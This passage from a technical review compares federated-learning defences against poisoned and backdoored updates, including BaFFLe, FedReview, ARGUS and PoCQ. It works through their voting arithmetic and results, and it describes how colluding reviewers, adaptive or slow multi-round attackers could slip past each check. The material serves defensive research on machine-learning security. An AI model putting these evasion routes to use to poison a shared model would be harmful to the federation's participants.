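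The number of liars also varies because the server draws new voters in every round. If 20% of the clients in a large federation are malicious, at least four of the ten voters will be malicious in about 12% of rounds, and at least five in about 3%. A quorum that is safe against the average number of liars will therefore fail in some rounds. The algorithm keeps no record of past votes, so a client can lie in every round without losing its eligibility to vote.

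Andreina and colleagues recognised both kinds of lie and said that the choice of quorum has to account for them. However, their experiments used one attacking client, and they don't describe any in which voters lied, so the arithmetic above is the main evidence on how well the scheme would work with dishonest voters.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST

The CIFAR-10 experiments had 100 clients with moderately non-IID data. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars in front of a striped wall as birds, and scaled up its update as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had done. Andreina and colleagues also distributed FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, among 3,550 clients. The attacker in those experiments tried to make the model mistake one whole class for another.

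In the main tests, training started from a model that had gone through 10,000 clean rounds. After 20 more rounds to build a history, the attacker attacked in rounds 30, 35 and 40, and the run ended after round 50. Andreina and colleagues compared three setups: votes by ten clients, a check by the server alone, and the clients' votes plus the server's. They gave the server between 1% and 10% of the data for CIFAR-10 and at most 1% for FEMNIST.

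On CIFAR-10, with a quorum of 5 and a history of 20, the client vote caught every attack and rejected 2.1 to 2.9% of sound rounds, while the server alone rejected 11 to 19% of them. Adding the server's vote to the client vote did not improve the results.

Much of the clients' advantage comes from requiring several of them to agree. If ten voters each raised false alarms 15% of the time and their mistakes were independent, five or more would object to the same sound model only about 1% of the time. The observed rate was two to three times higher, which could mean that voters tend to make the same mistakes or that clients with little data make more mistakes. The diversity of the clients' data probably also helps, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of requiring agreement. A fairer comparison would have raised the server's threshold until both methods gave equally few false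 alarms, then counted the attacks each one missed.

Any quorum from 5 to 7 worked well on CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, every quorum from 3 to 9 gave no errors, because all the voters detected the attacks. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an attack that mislabels a whole class shows up directly in that class's error rate, which the voters measure.

The length of the history mattered far more than the quorum. These are the shares of attacks that the client vote missed, with ranges covering the different ways of dividing the data:

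| History | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 10 models | 0–10% | 100% |
| 20 models | 0% | 0% |
| 30 models | 20–60% | 0–10% |

With a history of 10 on FEMNIST, the voters didn't reject any model, sound or poisoned. Andreina and colleagues suggest that the history was too short. On CIFAR-10, the same length worked well and the longest history did badly, which they think may be because its many small outliers made a new one harder to notice.

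They chose a history of 20 after seeing these results, so the perfect detection rates come from the same attacks they used to pick the setting. Someone running a real federation has no labelled attacks to tune on. They wouldn't know that a history of 10 had disabled the defence, because the voters would never object, which is also what happens when nobody attacks.

#### How much do a few attacks prove?

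Each setting was tested on very few attacks. Three attacks in each of five runs makes 15, but all the miss rates reported for CIFAR-10 are multiples of 10%, which fits ten attacks better. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of catching all $n$ attacks is $(1-p)^n$. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is 26% for ten attacks and 18% for 15. A perfect score therefore leaves open the possibility that the voters miss about one attack in five. Pooling the three ways of dividing the data would lower the bound to between 6 and 10%, but only if the tests were independent, and they all repeated the same backdoor on the same dataset.

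The false positive rates are based on more data. They are consistent with three or four rejections in 140 sound rounds, so the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 7%. Each false positive discards a whole round of training, whereas client-side cross-validation would discard only one group's contribution.

#### Early attacks, adaptive attacks and slow attacks

In another test, training started from scratch and the defence was switched on after about 500 rounds. The attacker had already planted backdoors in rounds 100 and 300, so the assumption that early models are clean was false. This did little harm on CIFAR-10, where the partly trained model lost the early backdoors within a round. Once the defence was running, the voters caught every further attack on CIFAR-10 and all but one on FEMNIST.

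Andreina and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker on CIFAR-10 who knew the test, the history length and the quorum. The attacker trained the poisoned model to keep classifying all of the attacker's own clean images correctly, so that only its answers on backdoored images changed. The voters still detected most of these attacks. Their explanation is that the attacker can control the model's mistakes on the attacker's own data but not on data the attacker has never seen. If that is right, the protection should be weaker when clients have similar data, or when the attacker controls enough clients to know what the others' data look like.

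All of these attacks replaced the model in a single round, which causes the kind of abrupt change the outlier test is meant to detect. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, concentrates on attacks spread over many rounds because they are more practical. These could be harder for BaFFLe to detect, because each step might be too small to stand out, and every poisoned model that passes the vote joins the history that voters use to judge the next one. *BackFed* also assumes that the server has no clean validation data, which would rule out the server-only version of the check, so the clients would have to do the checking.

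#### The cost of voting

Each voter downloads about 200 MB for the new model and its history. Ten voters therefore need about 2 GB per round, compared with 110 MB for all the checkers of Zhao and colleagues' image classifier, although the two schemes used different models. Voters could download less by keeping old models. In a federation of 100 clients, each client votes every tenth round on average and would need to fetch fewer than half of the 21 models in the history. With 3,550 clients, a voter will almost never have recent models from an earlier vote.

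### Naming the attacker: Siren and ARGUS

*Siren* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also had clients test the global model, but used their verdicts to start an investigation. Each client sets aside some of its data for testing and keeps the model it trained in the previous round. It then compares that model's accuracy with that of each new global model. If the global model does not beat the client's own by a set margin (four percentage points in the experiments), the client raises an alarm and continues training from its own model. This rule seems likely to produce false alarms, because an honest client will raise the alarm whenever its own model is nearly as good as the global one.

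If nobody raises an alarm, the server averages the updates as usual. Otherwise, it tests each client's model on 100 clean examples of its own. It treats a client as malicious if its model is at least ten points less accurate than the most accurate one, or if the angle between the two models' updates is more than 90 degrees. Clients that repeatedly fail these checks go on a blacklist, and those that later pass may return.

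The server also checks for false accusations. If the clients that raised alarms all have similarly accurate models, and the best silent client does about as well, the server concludes that the alarms were false and leaves those clients out of that round's average. This would catch a client that trains honestly and lies only about the global model, but it also excludes honest clients that raise an alarm by mistake. Guo and colleagues don't describe an experiment with false alarms, so it is unclear how often that would happen.

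In tests on clothing images with ten clients, four of whom had flipped their labels, Siren reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.5% for ordinary training without an attack. Accuracy stayed above 84% even when 80% of the clients were malicious. BaFFLe's vote couldn't withstand that many, since malicious voters would nearly always outnumber honest ones. Siren can because the server makes the final decision using its 100 examples, and the alarms mainly determine when it checks.

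That brings back two problems that BaFFLe avoids. The server needs clean data resembling the clients' data, and it must see each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. In *Siren+*, Guo, Wang and colleagues later added differential privacy to the design. They describe a fundamental conflict between defending against malicious updates and against participants who try to infer private data.

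*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, which is designed for networks without a server and also identifies attackers. Each participant exchanges models directly with a few neighbours. When a model arrives, the participant tries to reconstruct from it a backdoor trigger, which is a small pattern that makes the model assign any image to one particular class. If it finds one, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found in the same model. It rejects the model only if enough of them reconstructed a similar pattern, and after repeated rejections it permanently stops accepting models from that sender.

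Requiring the patterns to match makes agreement stronger evidence of a backdoor than it is in BaFFLe. BaFFLe's server counts only the objections, so five voters can reject a model even if each suspects a problem with a different class. Biswas and colleagues observed that false alarms caused by non-IID data produce random-looking patterns that differ between participants, while a real backdoor produces similar ones. A participant can therefore use a very sensitive test and let the comparison remove most of its false alarms.

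ARGUS cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from over 70% to below 7%, and kept accuracy within five percentage points of an ideal defence in which the attackers are known. To resist lying neighbours, it must require more matching reports than the expected number of attackers, and every participant needs more honest neighbours than that number.

Biswas and colleagues compared ARGUS with three other defences, but not with BaFFLe. ARGUS searches mainly for small patches that an attacker adds to an image, whereas the backdoors in BaFFLe's CIFAR-10 tests used a naturally occurring feature, such as a striped wall behind a car, so there was no added patch to reconstruct. ARGUS also gives up the privacy that BaFFLe was designed to preserve, because participants can trace a backdoor to its sender only if they receive that sender's individual model.

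## FedReview: randomly chosen reviewers rank every update

Like ARGUS, FedReview gives up some privacy to identify attackers, but it works in a federation with a server. In every round, a panel of clients receives all the individual updates and ranks them by how badly they perform on its members' own data. The server then discards the worst-ranked updates.

*FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence designed for servers that have no test data and no record of each client's past behaviour. FLTrust needs the test data, and another defence, FLDetector, needs the record because it looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent with their earlier ones. FLDetector therefore doesn't work against clients that leave and rejoin under new identification numbers.

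The paper first appeared in February 2024. The revised version doesn't list a journal or conference, and the paper isn't on the publication list of co-author Baochun Li's group at the University of Toronto, so it may not have gone through peer review. The revision leaves out two tables that contain the scheme's weakest results, one for federations with more attackers and one for non-IID data.

### From losses to votes

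A round has six steps:

1. The server picks the clients for the round (ten in most of the experiments), which train and send in their updates.
2. It picks the same number of reviewers at random from the clients that are not training in this round, so that nobody reviews their own update. Every reviewer receives every update.
3. Each reviewer adds each update separately to the global model and calculates the resulting model's average loss on its own training data.
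4. The reviewer counts the updates with unusually high losses and ranks all the updates from highest loss to lowest. It sends the server the count and the ranking.
5. The server takes the median of the counts, $n_{adv}$, as the number of updates to remove.
6. The top $n_{adv}$ updates in each ranking receive one vote each. The server removes the $n_{adv}$ updates with the most votes and averages the rest.

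To decide which losses are unusually high, let $L_c$ be the loss of update $c$ on the reviewer's data and $M$ the median of all the losses. The reviewer flags update $c$ if

$$L_c > M + k\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_j\,(L_j - M)^2}$$

The square root is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far a typical loss lies from the median. The default is $k = 1$. Zheng and colleagues use medians because a few enormous losses would inflate the mean and standard deviation, and the poisoned updates might then not look unusual. Like the yes-or-no votes in client-side cross-validation, rankings limit a dishonest reviewer's influence.

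Zhao and colleagues ruled out sending every update to every client because it would use too many resources. FedReview uses fewer because fewer clients train and review. Ten reviewers download ten updates each, or 100 in total, and also need the current global model. With 30 clients and 30 reviewers, the total rises to 900. Zheng and colleagues call the extra communication and computation the scheme's main drawback. They suggest pruning the models or training for fewer rounds. They report that FedReview usually remained far more accurate than the alternatives even after 40 rounds instead of 100.

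The reviewers see each client's individual update, which reduces privacy. If 20% of clients are malicious, about 89% of ten-member panels include at least one of them. The scheme also can't run under ordinary secure aggregation.

### An example with ten updates

Suppose eight honest clients (A to H) and two attackers (I and J) send in updates, and one reviewer measures these invented losses:

| A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
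|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.90 | 2.30 |

The median is 0.57 and the median absolute deviation is about 0.045, so the threshold is 0.615. H, I and J exceed it. The reviewer reports a count of 3 and a ranking that starts with J, I and H.

Suppose the panel has eight honest reviewers and two malicious ones. The honest reviewers report counts of 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and both malicious reviewers report 0. The median is 3, so the top three updates in each ranking receive a vote. The honest reviewers all put I and J at the top but disagree about third place. The malicious reviewers put A, B and C at the top and the poisoned updates at the bottom.

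| Update | Votes from honest reviewers | Votes from malicious reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| J | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| H | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| G | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The server removes I, J and H, so it gets rid of both poisoned updates and loses one sound one.

Dishonest reviewers can exploit the third removal. If the honest reviewers had spread their third votes so that each sound update received one, the two malicious reviewers could have agreed to vote against the same sound update and had it removed with three votes.

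### Why the threshold flags sound updates

Half of the losses lie within one median absolute deviation of the median, by definition. If the losses are spread symmetrically, the other half are split equally above and below that range, so a quarter of the losses lie above the threshold. In a round without attackers, a reviewer will therefore flag two or three of the ten updates on average, and the server will remove about that many.

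Zheng and colleagues treat the median absolute deviation as a robust version of the standard deviation, but for normally distributed losses it is only about two thirds as large. A reviewer would need $k = 3$ to set the threshold at about two standard deviations and flag only about 2% of sound updates.

The false positive rate falls during an attack, because the poisoned updates raise both the median and the typical distance from it. If a fifth of the updates have very high losses and the rest are normally distributed, the default threshold flags roughly a tenth of the sound updates. The server would then typically remove two poisoned updates and about one sound one, as in the example, for a precision of around 70%. Zheng and colleagues claim "high precision" but don't report figures for precision, false positives or false negatives.

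They do mention that the scheme discards honest updates, and present this as an advantage. Without an attack, FedReview was slightly more accurate than plain averaging on three of the four datasets, which they attribute to its removal of low-quality honest updates:

| Dataset | Plain average, no attack | FedReview, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 85.45% | 85.70% |
| EMNIST | 81.06% | 80.45% |
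| CIFAR-10 | 87.76% | 87.80% |
| FEMNIST | 62.46% | 62.56% |

The gains are at most a quarter of a percentage point, and the paper gives no margins of error, so they could be due to chance. The table does show that losing some sound updates in every round did little harm here, as expected when clients have similar data, because the remaining updates contain much the same information.

### Accuracy under attack

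The experiments used 100 clients, with ten training in each round, except on FEMNIST, which had 3,597 clients and 30 per round. Purchase-100 contains shopping records in 100 classes, and EMNIST contains handwritten characters. Twenty per cent of the clients were malicious. Malicious clients that the server chose as reviewers submitted false rankings that put the poisoned updates below the sound ones. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether these reviewers also lied about the count.

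The attackers sent the average update in reverse, multiplied by a factor $\lambda$. If two of ten clients do this and the other eight roughly agree, the plain average moves the model by

$$\frac{8 - 2\lambda}{10}$$

of a normal step. With $\lambda = 3$ the model still advances slowly, with $\lambda = 4$ it stands still, and with $\lambda = 5$ it goes backwards. The results for undefended training on Purchase-100 fit this arithmetic: accuracy was 62.33%, 18.44% and 0.35% respectively. FedReview stayed between 82% and 84% in all three cases.

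These are the accuracies with $\lambda = 5$. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several updates instead of one, and ARFED is a more recent defence that removes outliers:

| Defence | Purchase-100 | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 0.35% | 2.13% | 10.00% | 3.41% |
| Multi-Krum | 14.26% | 2.20% | 10.00% | 38.75% |
| Median | 37.59% | 30.20% | 10.08% | 49.08% |
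| Trimmed mean | 52.14% | 48.34% | 11.29% | 23.16% |
| ARFED | 49.96% | 62.78% | 66.19% | 51.43% |
| FedReview | 82.98% | 78.70% | 84.56% | 56.54% |
| Plain average, no attack | 85.45% | 81.06% | 87.76% | 62.46% |

FedReview's accuracy came within about two to six points of training without an attack, and beat the best alternative by anywhere from 5 points (on FEMNIST) to 31 points (on Purchase-100). In a separate test, having 10% of clients drop out for a round and then rejoin barely affected accuracy.

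However, this attack was less subtle than the min-max and min-sum attacks often used in earlier work, which push the model as far as possible while keeping the poisoned update about as close to the honest updates as they are to each other. Zheng and colleagues showed that these attacks usually amount to the same reversed update with a factor that changes from round to round. On Purchase-100 the factor varied between −1 and 2, too little to do serious damage when clients trained for five passes over their data. Zheng and colleagues therefore chose larger factors, which do more harm but also make the poisoned updates easier to recognise, because a model that has moved five steps backwards will have a high loss on almost anyone's data.

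#### Non-IID data

The earlier version of the paper tested unevenly distributed data in two ways. One gave each client only some of the classes. The other divided the examples using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard method in which a smaller $\alpha$ makes the clients' data more different. The original scheme's accuracy on EMNIST was no better than random guessing with both values of $\alpha$.

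Zheng and colleagues then had reviewers draw a class-balanced sample from their data before testing, so that common classes didn't dominate the loss, and raised the clients' learning rate from 0.01 to 0.015.

| Data | FedReview, attacked | Modified FedReview, attacked | Plain average, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, $\alpha = 1$ | 49.29% | 49.73% | 51.94% |
| Purchase-100, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 42.40% | 46.94% | 49.93% |
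| Purchase-100, some classes only | 82.81% | 84.63% | 88.85% |
| EMNIST, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.13% | 72.90% | 74.83% |
| EMNIST, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 2.13% | 60.18% | 72.24% |
| EMNIST, some classes only | 70.15% | 72.51% | 76.47% |

The earlier version gave the remaining loss of accuracy as 2 to 4%, which is wrong for EMNIST with $\alpha = 0.1$, where the loss is 12 points. The revision uses "in most settings" instead. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of balanced reviewing from that of faster training. Balancing can't help a reviewer who has no examples of a class to give more weight to.

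### How often do honest reviewers have a majority?

Zheng and colleagues found that FedReview usually removed every poisoned update as long as fewer than half of the reviewers were malicious. They add that with 20% malicious clients and at least ten clients per round, honest reviewers equal or outnumber malicious ones more than 99% of the time. The figure is correct (99.4% for ten reviewers), but it includes panels that are split five to five, which don't meet their own condition. The chance of a strict honest majority is

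$$\sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{10}{i}\,0.2^i\,0.8^{10-i} \approx 0.967$$

so about three rounds in 100 lack one. This treats the ten draws as independent. In a federation of exactly 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the chance is slightly better, at 97.5%.

Larger panels are much safer, while larger shares of malicious clients quickly make small panels unreliable. These are the chances that a panel lacks an honest majority:

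| Malicious clients | Ten reviewers | Thirty reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 36.7% | 17.5% |

Even an honest majority can fail if the malicious reviewers choose their votes well. Suppose six honest reviewers all rank the poisoned updates I and J worst, and split their third votes equally between the sound updates A and B. Four malicious reviewers vote for A, B and C. A and B then have seven votes each, and I and J have six. If the server removes three updates, it discards A and B and keeps one of the poisoned ones. The malicious reviewers would have to predict which sound updates the others will rank worst, but they can test all the updates too.

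In the earlier version of the paper, the scheme deteriorated quickly as the share of attackers grew. With 30% malicious clients, accuracy fell to 43.26% on Purchase-100 and 2.13% on EMNIST. Lowering $k$ to 0.5 raised accuracy to 75.44% and 68.61%, respectively. With 40% malicious clients, accuracy was below 4% on both datasets for either value of $k$.

Changing $k$ doesn't change who sits on the panel, so dishonest reviewers can't be the whole explanation. The threshold also fails when half of the updates are poisoned. Suppose five honest updates have losses ranging from 0.50 to 0.60, and five attackers send the same poisoned update, with a loss of 2.00. The median loss is 1.30, halfway between 0.60 and 2.00, and the median absolute deviation is 0.70. With $k = 1$ the threshold is exactly 2.00, so no update exceeds it and an honest reviewer reports a count of zero. With $k = 0.5$ the threshold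 is 1.65 and the reviewer flags all five poisoned updates. If six of the ten updates are poisoned, the median is the loss of a poisoned update and no value of $k$ helps. When 30% of clients are malicious, about one round in ten has exactly five poisoned updates, and about one in 20 has more.

Zheng and colleagues also derive a bound on how fast training converges, but the bound isn't evidence that the reviewing works, because they assume that the reviewers make the server far less likely to accept a malicious client's update than an honest one's.

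A defence can tolerate more attackers if it has a tester that everyone trusts. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) also judges updates by their loss, but on a trustworthy dataset held by an honest server or by a trusted client temporarily acting as the server. The method needs only one honest client besides the server. It avoids the problem of dishonest reviewers, but it requires clean data, which FedReview does not.

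### Why ranking by loss can miss a backdoor

All the attacks in the FedReview experiments aimed to reduce the model's overall accuracy. Loss is a good measure for detecting such attacks, because an update that doesn't raise the loss on several honest clients' data probably hasn't reduced overall accuracy much. Even an attacker who knows the scheme has to choose between doing harm and avoiding detection. Zheng and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker that tried out its updates on simulated reviewers. They say FedReview substantially limited the damage, but the revised version of their paper gives no figures.

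A backdoor attacker doesn't face the same choice, because it wants the model to work normally on ordinary inputs. Suppose one in 1,000 of a reviewer's images contains the feature that triggers the backdoor, and the poisoned update raises the loss on those images from 0.5 to 5. The reviewer's average loss rises by only 0.0045, a tenth of the median absolute deviation in the example with ten updates, so the poisoned update could end up anywhere in the ranking. If the reviewer has no such images, the backdoor may not affect its loss at all.

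Averaging over all classes can hide broader attacks too. If an attack raises the loss for one class by 2, the average over ten equally common classes rises by 0.2, enough to stand out in the example. With 100 classes, the rise is only 0.02 and would be missed. The checkers in client-side cross-validation and the voters in BaFFLe look at each class separately, so they have a better chance of noticing such attacks.

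FedReview should still make it harder to plant a backdoor in a single round, because reviewers test each update alone and an oversized one will usually overshoot. The attacker could instead send normal-sized updates over many rounds, or keep sending oversized ones until it gets a panel without an honest majority. The scheme keeps no record of whose updates it has removed, so the attacker can retry without penalty. With ten reviewers and 20% malicious clients, such a panel comes up about three times in 100 rounds. Later rounds can repair the damage that one bad round does to overall accuracy, but the backdoor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted in a single round faded only gradually.

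## PoCQ: peer committees that publish their evidence when there is no server

FedReview depends on a server to pick the reviewers, count their votes and discard updates. Without a server, the clients have to do this themselves, and they may not have the same evidence. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, point out that a malicious client can send different models to different neighbours. If one neighbour receives a sound model and another a poisoned one, the two neighbours will disagree about the sender even though both are honest.

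Private test data make such disagreements hard to settle. Suppose a hospital reports that an update lowers the model's accuracy on its own patients by 12 percentage points. The other clients can't repeat the test without those patients' private records, so they can't tell whether the hospital is lying, has unusual patients, or has found a real attack.

Proof of Contribution Quality (PoCQ) tries to solve this with small committees of clients that compare each update with other updates instead of testing it on private data. The committees publish the numbers behind their votes so that others can redo at least part of the calculation.

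### Neighbours that decide for themselves

Clients can avoid the problem of agreement by not trying to agree. In UBAR, which *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) introduced, each client filters its neighbours' models for its own use. It first picks the models closest to its own, then drops those that do badly on its own training examples. As *Basil* (2021) sets out the rule, client $i$ updates its model $x_i$ to

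$$\alpha x_i + (1-\alpha)R_i - \eta\nabla f_i(x_i)$$

where $R_i$ is the average of the neighbours' models that passed both filters, $\alpha$ is the weight the client gives to its own model, and the last term is an ordinary training step on its own data. If no neighbour passes, the client uses a single neighbour's model for $R_i$.

Fang and colleagues object that UBAR requires each client to know what share of its neighbours is malicious, and that it can't guarantee every honest client an accurate model. In their method, BALANCE, each client accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close to the client's own in both direction and size. They proved that the honest clients' models converge to the neighbourhood of a good solution, under assumptions that don't include knowing the number of attackers. They tested the method against nine attacks on five datasets, including cases where each client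 had examples of only three classes.

A false accusation is almost harmless in these schemes, because a client that wrongly rejects a neighbour loses only that neighbour's model. However, the clients end up with separate models instead of one global model, and a sender rejected by one neighbour can still attack the others. To train a single model and expel attackers from the whole network, the clients must agree on which senders to reject.

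### Committees and blockchains

Most schemes with shared verdicts record them on a blockchain, a ledger that many participants store and nobody can alter unnoticed. Each block of entries contains a hash of the previous block. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and changing a single digit of the data changes it completely. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) warns against adding a blockchain by default, because only a concrete need, such as auditing or accountability, justifies the overheads.

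In *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2020) used a blockchain to store the global model and exchange the clients' updates. A committee tested the updates on its members' own data. Chen, Asif and colleagues (2021) developed the idea into VBFL in *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus*. In every round of VBFL, each client is a worker that trains, a validator that checks the updates, or a miner that collects the votes into blocks. Every validator receives every update, trains for one pass over its own data to help it judge the updates' accuracy, and votes for or against each one. The clients then combine the updates that have at least as many votes for as against.

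Participants earn stake, a running total of rewards, and the miner with the most stake writes the block. With 15% of devices adding random noise to their models, VBFL reached 87% accuracy on MNIST, 7.4 times the accuracy of undefended training. But validators earn rewards for casting votes, whether or not the votes are honest. The rules blacklist workers whose updates fail in several consecutive rounds, but they contain no comparable penalty for validators who lie. Such a penalty would be hard to enforce because the evidence for each vote is private.

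A later scheme, LBFL, reduces communication by using a selected committee and a single miner. Its validators also retrain models. LBFL rewards clients partly for how much data they hold and how many training passes they complete, both of which are hard for others to verify.

#### Committees that compare updates

In *Biscotti*, Shayan, Fung and colleagues assumed that participants have no suitable validation models, so the committee instead compares the updates with one another using Multi-Krum. A lottery weighted by stake selects the committee's members. Before they see an update, other participants supply random noise to mask it. If a majority approves the masked version, a second committee includes the unmasked update in a total that it computes using secure aggregation. The ledger records this total and a cryptographic commitment to each update, which lets participants check the total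 without seeing the individual updates.

Committee members who receive the same masked updates should get the same Multi-Krum result, whereas two honest validators with different test data may disagree. Biscotti assumes that attackers hold at most 30% of the stake, and its threat model excludes backdoors and attacks adapted to the defence.

*Secure and Efficient Decentralized Federated Learning with Data Representation Protection*, by Qin, Deng and colleagues, describes BlockDFL, which combines private testing with comparison. Several clients called aggregators each test a sample of updates on their own test data, then average some of the better ones into a candidate for the next global update. A group of verifiers scores the candidates with Krum, and each verifier votes only for a candidate that scores better than at least two thirds of them. Qin and colleagues report that BlockDFL remained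 accurate when up to 40% of participants were malicious and relabeled one class as another. Verifiers with the same candidates can check each other's scores, but they can't repeat an aggregator's private tests.

In *SwarmShield* (Justine, Manamohan and colleagues, 2026), an elected leader groups similar models using the parameters of selected layers, gives each participant a trust score, and logs the results on a blockchain. The blockchain makes it hard to alter a score later, but other participants would need the same parameters to check whether the leader calculated it honestly.

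### A round of PoCQ

Abed, Sabar and colleagues (2026), in *PoCQ*, first presented their scheme in June 2026 and have since changed it considerably. In the revised version, a round works like this:

1. Each client trains the global model on its own data. Before showing its update to anyone, it publishes a signed commitment containing the update's hash and the norm of each layer. The norm is the length of the layer's update when its numbers are treated as the coordinates of an arrow.
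2. The scheme assigns a small committee to each client, and the assignments are public. The client sends its full update only to its committee.
3. The committee compares the update's layer norms and direction with a reference based on the median of the updates it already holds.
4. Its members publish signed votes together with the values behind them. The ledger stores the hashes, norms and votes, but not the updates.
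5. Other clients recompute what they can and look for votes that contradict the published numbers.
6. The scheme temporarily suspends clients on statistical evidence, such as repeated rejections. It removes a client permanently only if the published record proves a violation.

The commitment prevents a client from changing its update after seeing what others sent, because the changed update would no longer match the hash. Hashes also reveal exact copies, since identical updates produce the same one.

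In the earlier version, clients invited themselves onto committees and the client under review decided which invitations to accept, so an attacker could have accepted invitations only from accomplices. Assigning committees prevents this as long as attackers can't influence the assignment.

### Why norms are not enough

In the earlier version of PoCQ, committee members compared only the length of the whole update. A member objected if the update was more than 4 times as long as the member's own. This catches an attacker who multiplies its update by ten, but not one who reverses it.

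Suppose an update has just two parameters and the committee's reference is $(3, 4)$, which has a norm of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. An honest client sends $(4, 3)$, which also has a norm of 5. An attacker reverses the signs and sends $(-4,-3)$. Its norm is still 5, because squaring removes the signs. The cosine of the angle to the reference reveals the difference:

$$\frac{4\times3+3\times4}{5\times5}=0.96 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-4\times3-3\times4}{5\times5}=-0.96$$

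Here are the same calculations for a few other updates:

| Update | Norm relative to reference | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Honest client: $(4, 3)$ | 1 | 0.96 |
| Reversed: $(-4, -3)$ | 1 | −0.96 |
| Multiplied by ten: $(40, 30)$ | 10 | 0.96 |
| Honest client with unusual data: $(4, -3)$ | 1 | 0 |
| Careful attacker: $(5, 0)$ | 1 | 0.6 |

The norm reveals the oversized update, and the cosine reveals the reversed one. But the honest client with unusual data looks more suspicious than the careful attacker, so no thresholds on these two measurements would accept the honest client and reject the attacker.

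The norm check alone would have left a serious gap. As in the FedReview arithmetic, training stalls when a fifth of the clients reverse the average update and multiply it by 4, and the earlier rule accepted updates of that size.

Measuring each layer separately also exposes changes that barely affect the norm of the whole update. Suppose an update has one layer with a norm of 10 and another with a norm of 0.1. An attacker who multiplies the smaller layer by ten increases the norm of the whole update by only 0.5%, but makes that layer's norm ten times too large.

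### How much of a vote can others recompute?

Any client can recompute the norm test from the ledger. If a committee member claims that a layer's norm was too large, but the published norms show it was within the limits, the member's signed vote proves that they made a false accusation. The proof relies on the accuser's own statement, so it holds however many other members told the same lie.

The direction test is harder to repeat, because calculating a cosine requires the updates themselves. Someone who doubts a committee's verdict has to issue a challenge, and the reference updates must then be disclosed. A client accused of sending a reversed update can disprove the accusation only by exposing other clients' updates. A malicious client might also issue challenges just to see those updates, so the rules need to deter unfounded challenges.

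In PoCQ, a committee member who wants to reject a sound update would do better to report the norms truthfully and lie about the cosine, because the ledger alone wouldn't expose that lie.

Even the norm test depends on the published norms being correct. Outsiders can't confirm this from the hash, because recalculating the norms requires the full update. One honest committee member should be enough to notice false norms. But if a client and its whole committee collude, they can publish matching false norms without outsiders noticing.

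Recomputation can show that a committee member applied the rule correctly, but not that the rule correctly identified an attack.

### From majority opinion to graded penalties

The earlier version treated any vote that differed from the committee's verdict as dishonest. Each client started with a reputation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The committee scored each update by averaging its members' votes (+1 or −1), weighted by their reputations, and accepted the update if the score was positive.

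If a committee had three liars and two honest members, all of equal reputation, a sound update would score $(2-3)/5=-0.2$ and be rejected. The rules would then reward the liars for agreeing with the verdict and penalise the honest members for "bad-mouthing", a penalty meant for false accusations, although they had made none.

Mistakes could also cost an honest client its place. In each round, a client's reputation moved towards the score of its own update and then towards its result as a checker, with 80% of the old value retained at each step. A client whose update failed got 0 as a checker. If its committee rejected the update unanimously, its reputation went from $R$ to

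$$0.8\times\max(0,\ 0.8R-0.2)$$

A client's reputation would fall from a perfect 1 to 0.48 after one such round, 0.15 after two and 0 after three. After the first five rounds, any client below 0.1 was permanently banned, so three bad rounds in a row could expel a hospital with a perfect record.

The revision permanently removes clients only for violations that the record proves, such as a vote that contradicts the published norms or a copied update. A client whose update merely looks strange is at most suspended, so an honest client can return. This makes false positives less damaging but also gives attackers another chance if the only evidence against them is statistical.

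### Results on PathMNIST

PathMNIST contains small images of colon tissue in nine classes. Abed and colleagues divided it among 20 clients. In the earlier experiments, four of them added random noise with a variance of 1 to their updates. These are the final accuracies, where a smaller $\alpha$ again means more uneven data:

| Scheme | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, attacked | 17.2% | 17.2% | 17.4% |
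| LBFL, attacked | 20.4% | 52.1% | 75.4% |
| VBFL, attacked | 31.9% | 59.7% | 61.0% |
| PoCQ, attacked | 66.0% | 78.4% | 79.0% |
| PoCQ, no attack | 73.4% | 80.0% | 80.1% |

The paper labels the last column IID, but a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha=1$ still gives clients noticeably different data. The advertised accuracy gain of "34.1%" is the difference between 66.0% and 31.9%, so it is in percentage points.

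Noise this strong is easy for PoCQ to detect. If honest training changes a typical parameter by 0.01, noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the update about 100 times as long as an honest one, far above the limit of 4. The speed of detection is also less remarkable than it sounds, because PoCQ banned every attacker in round 6, the first round in which the rules allowed a ban.

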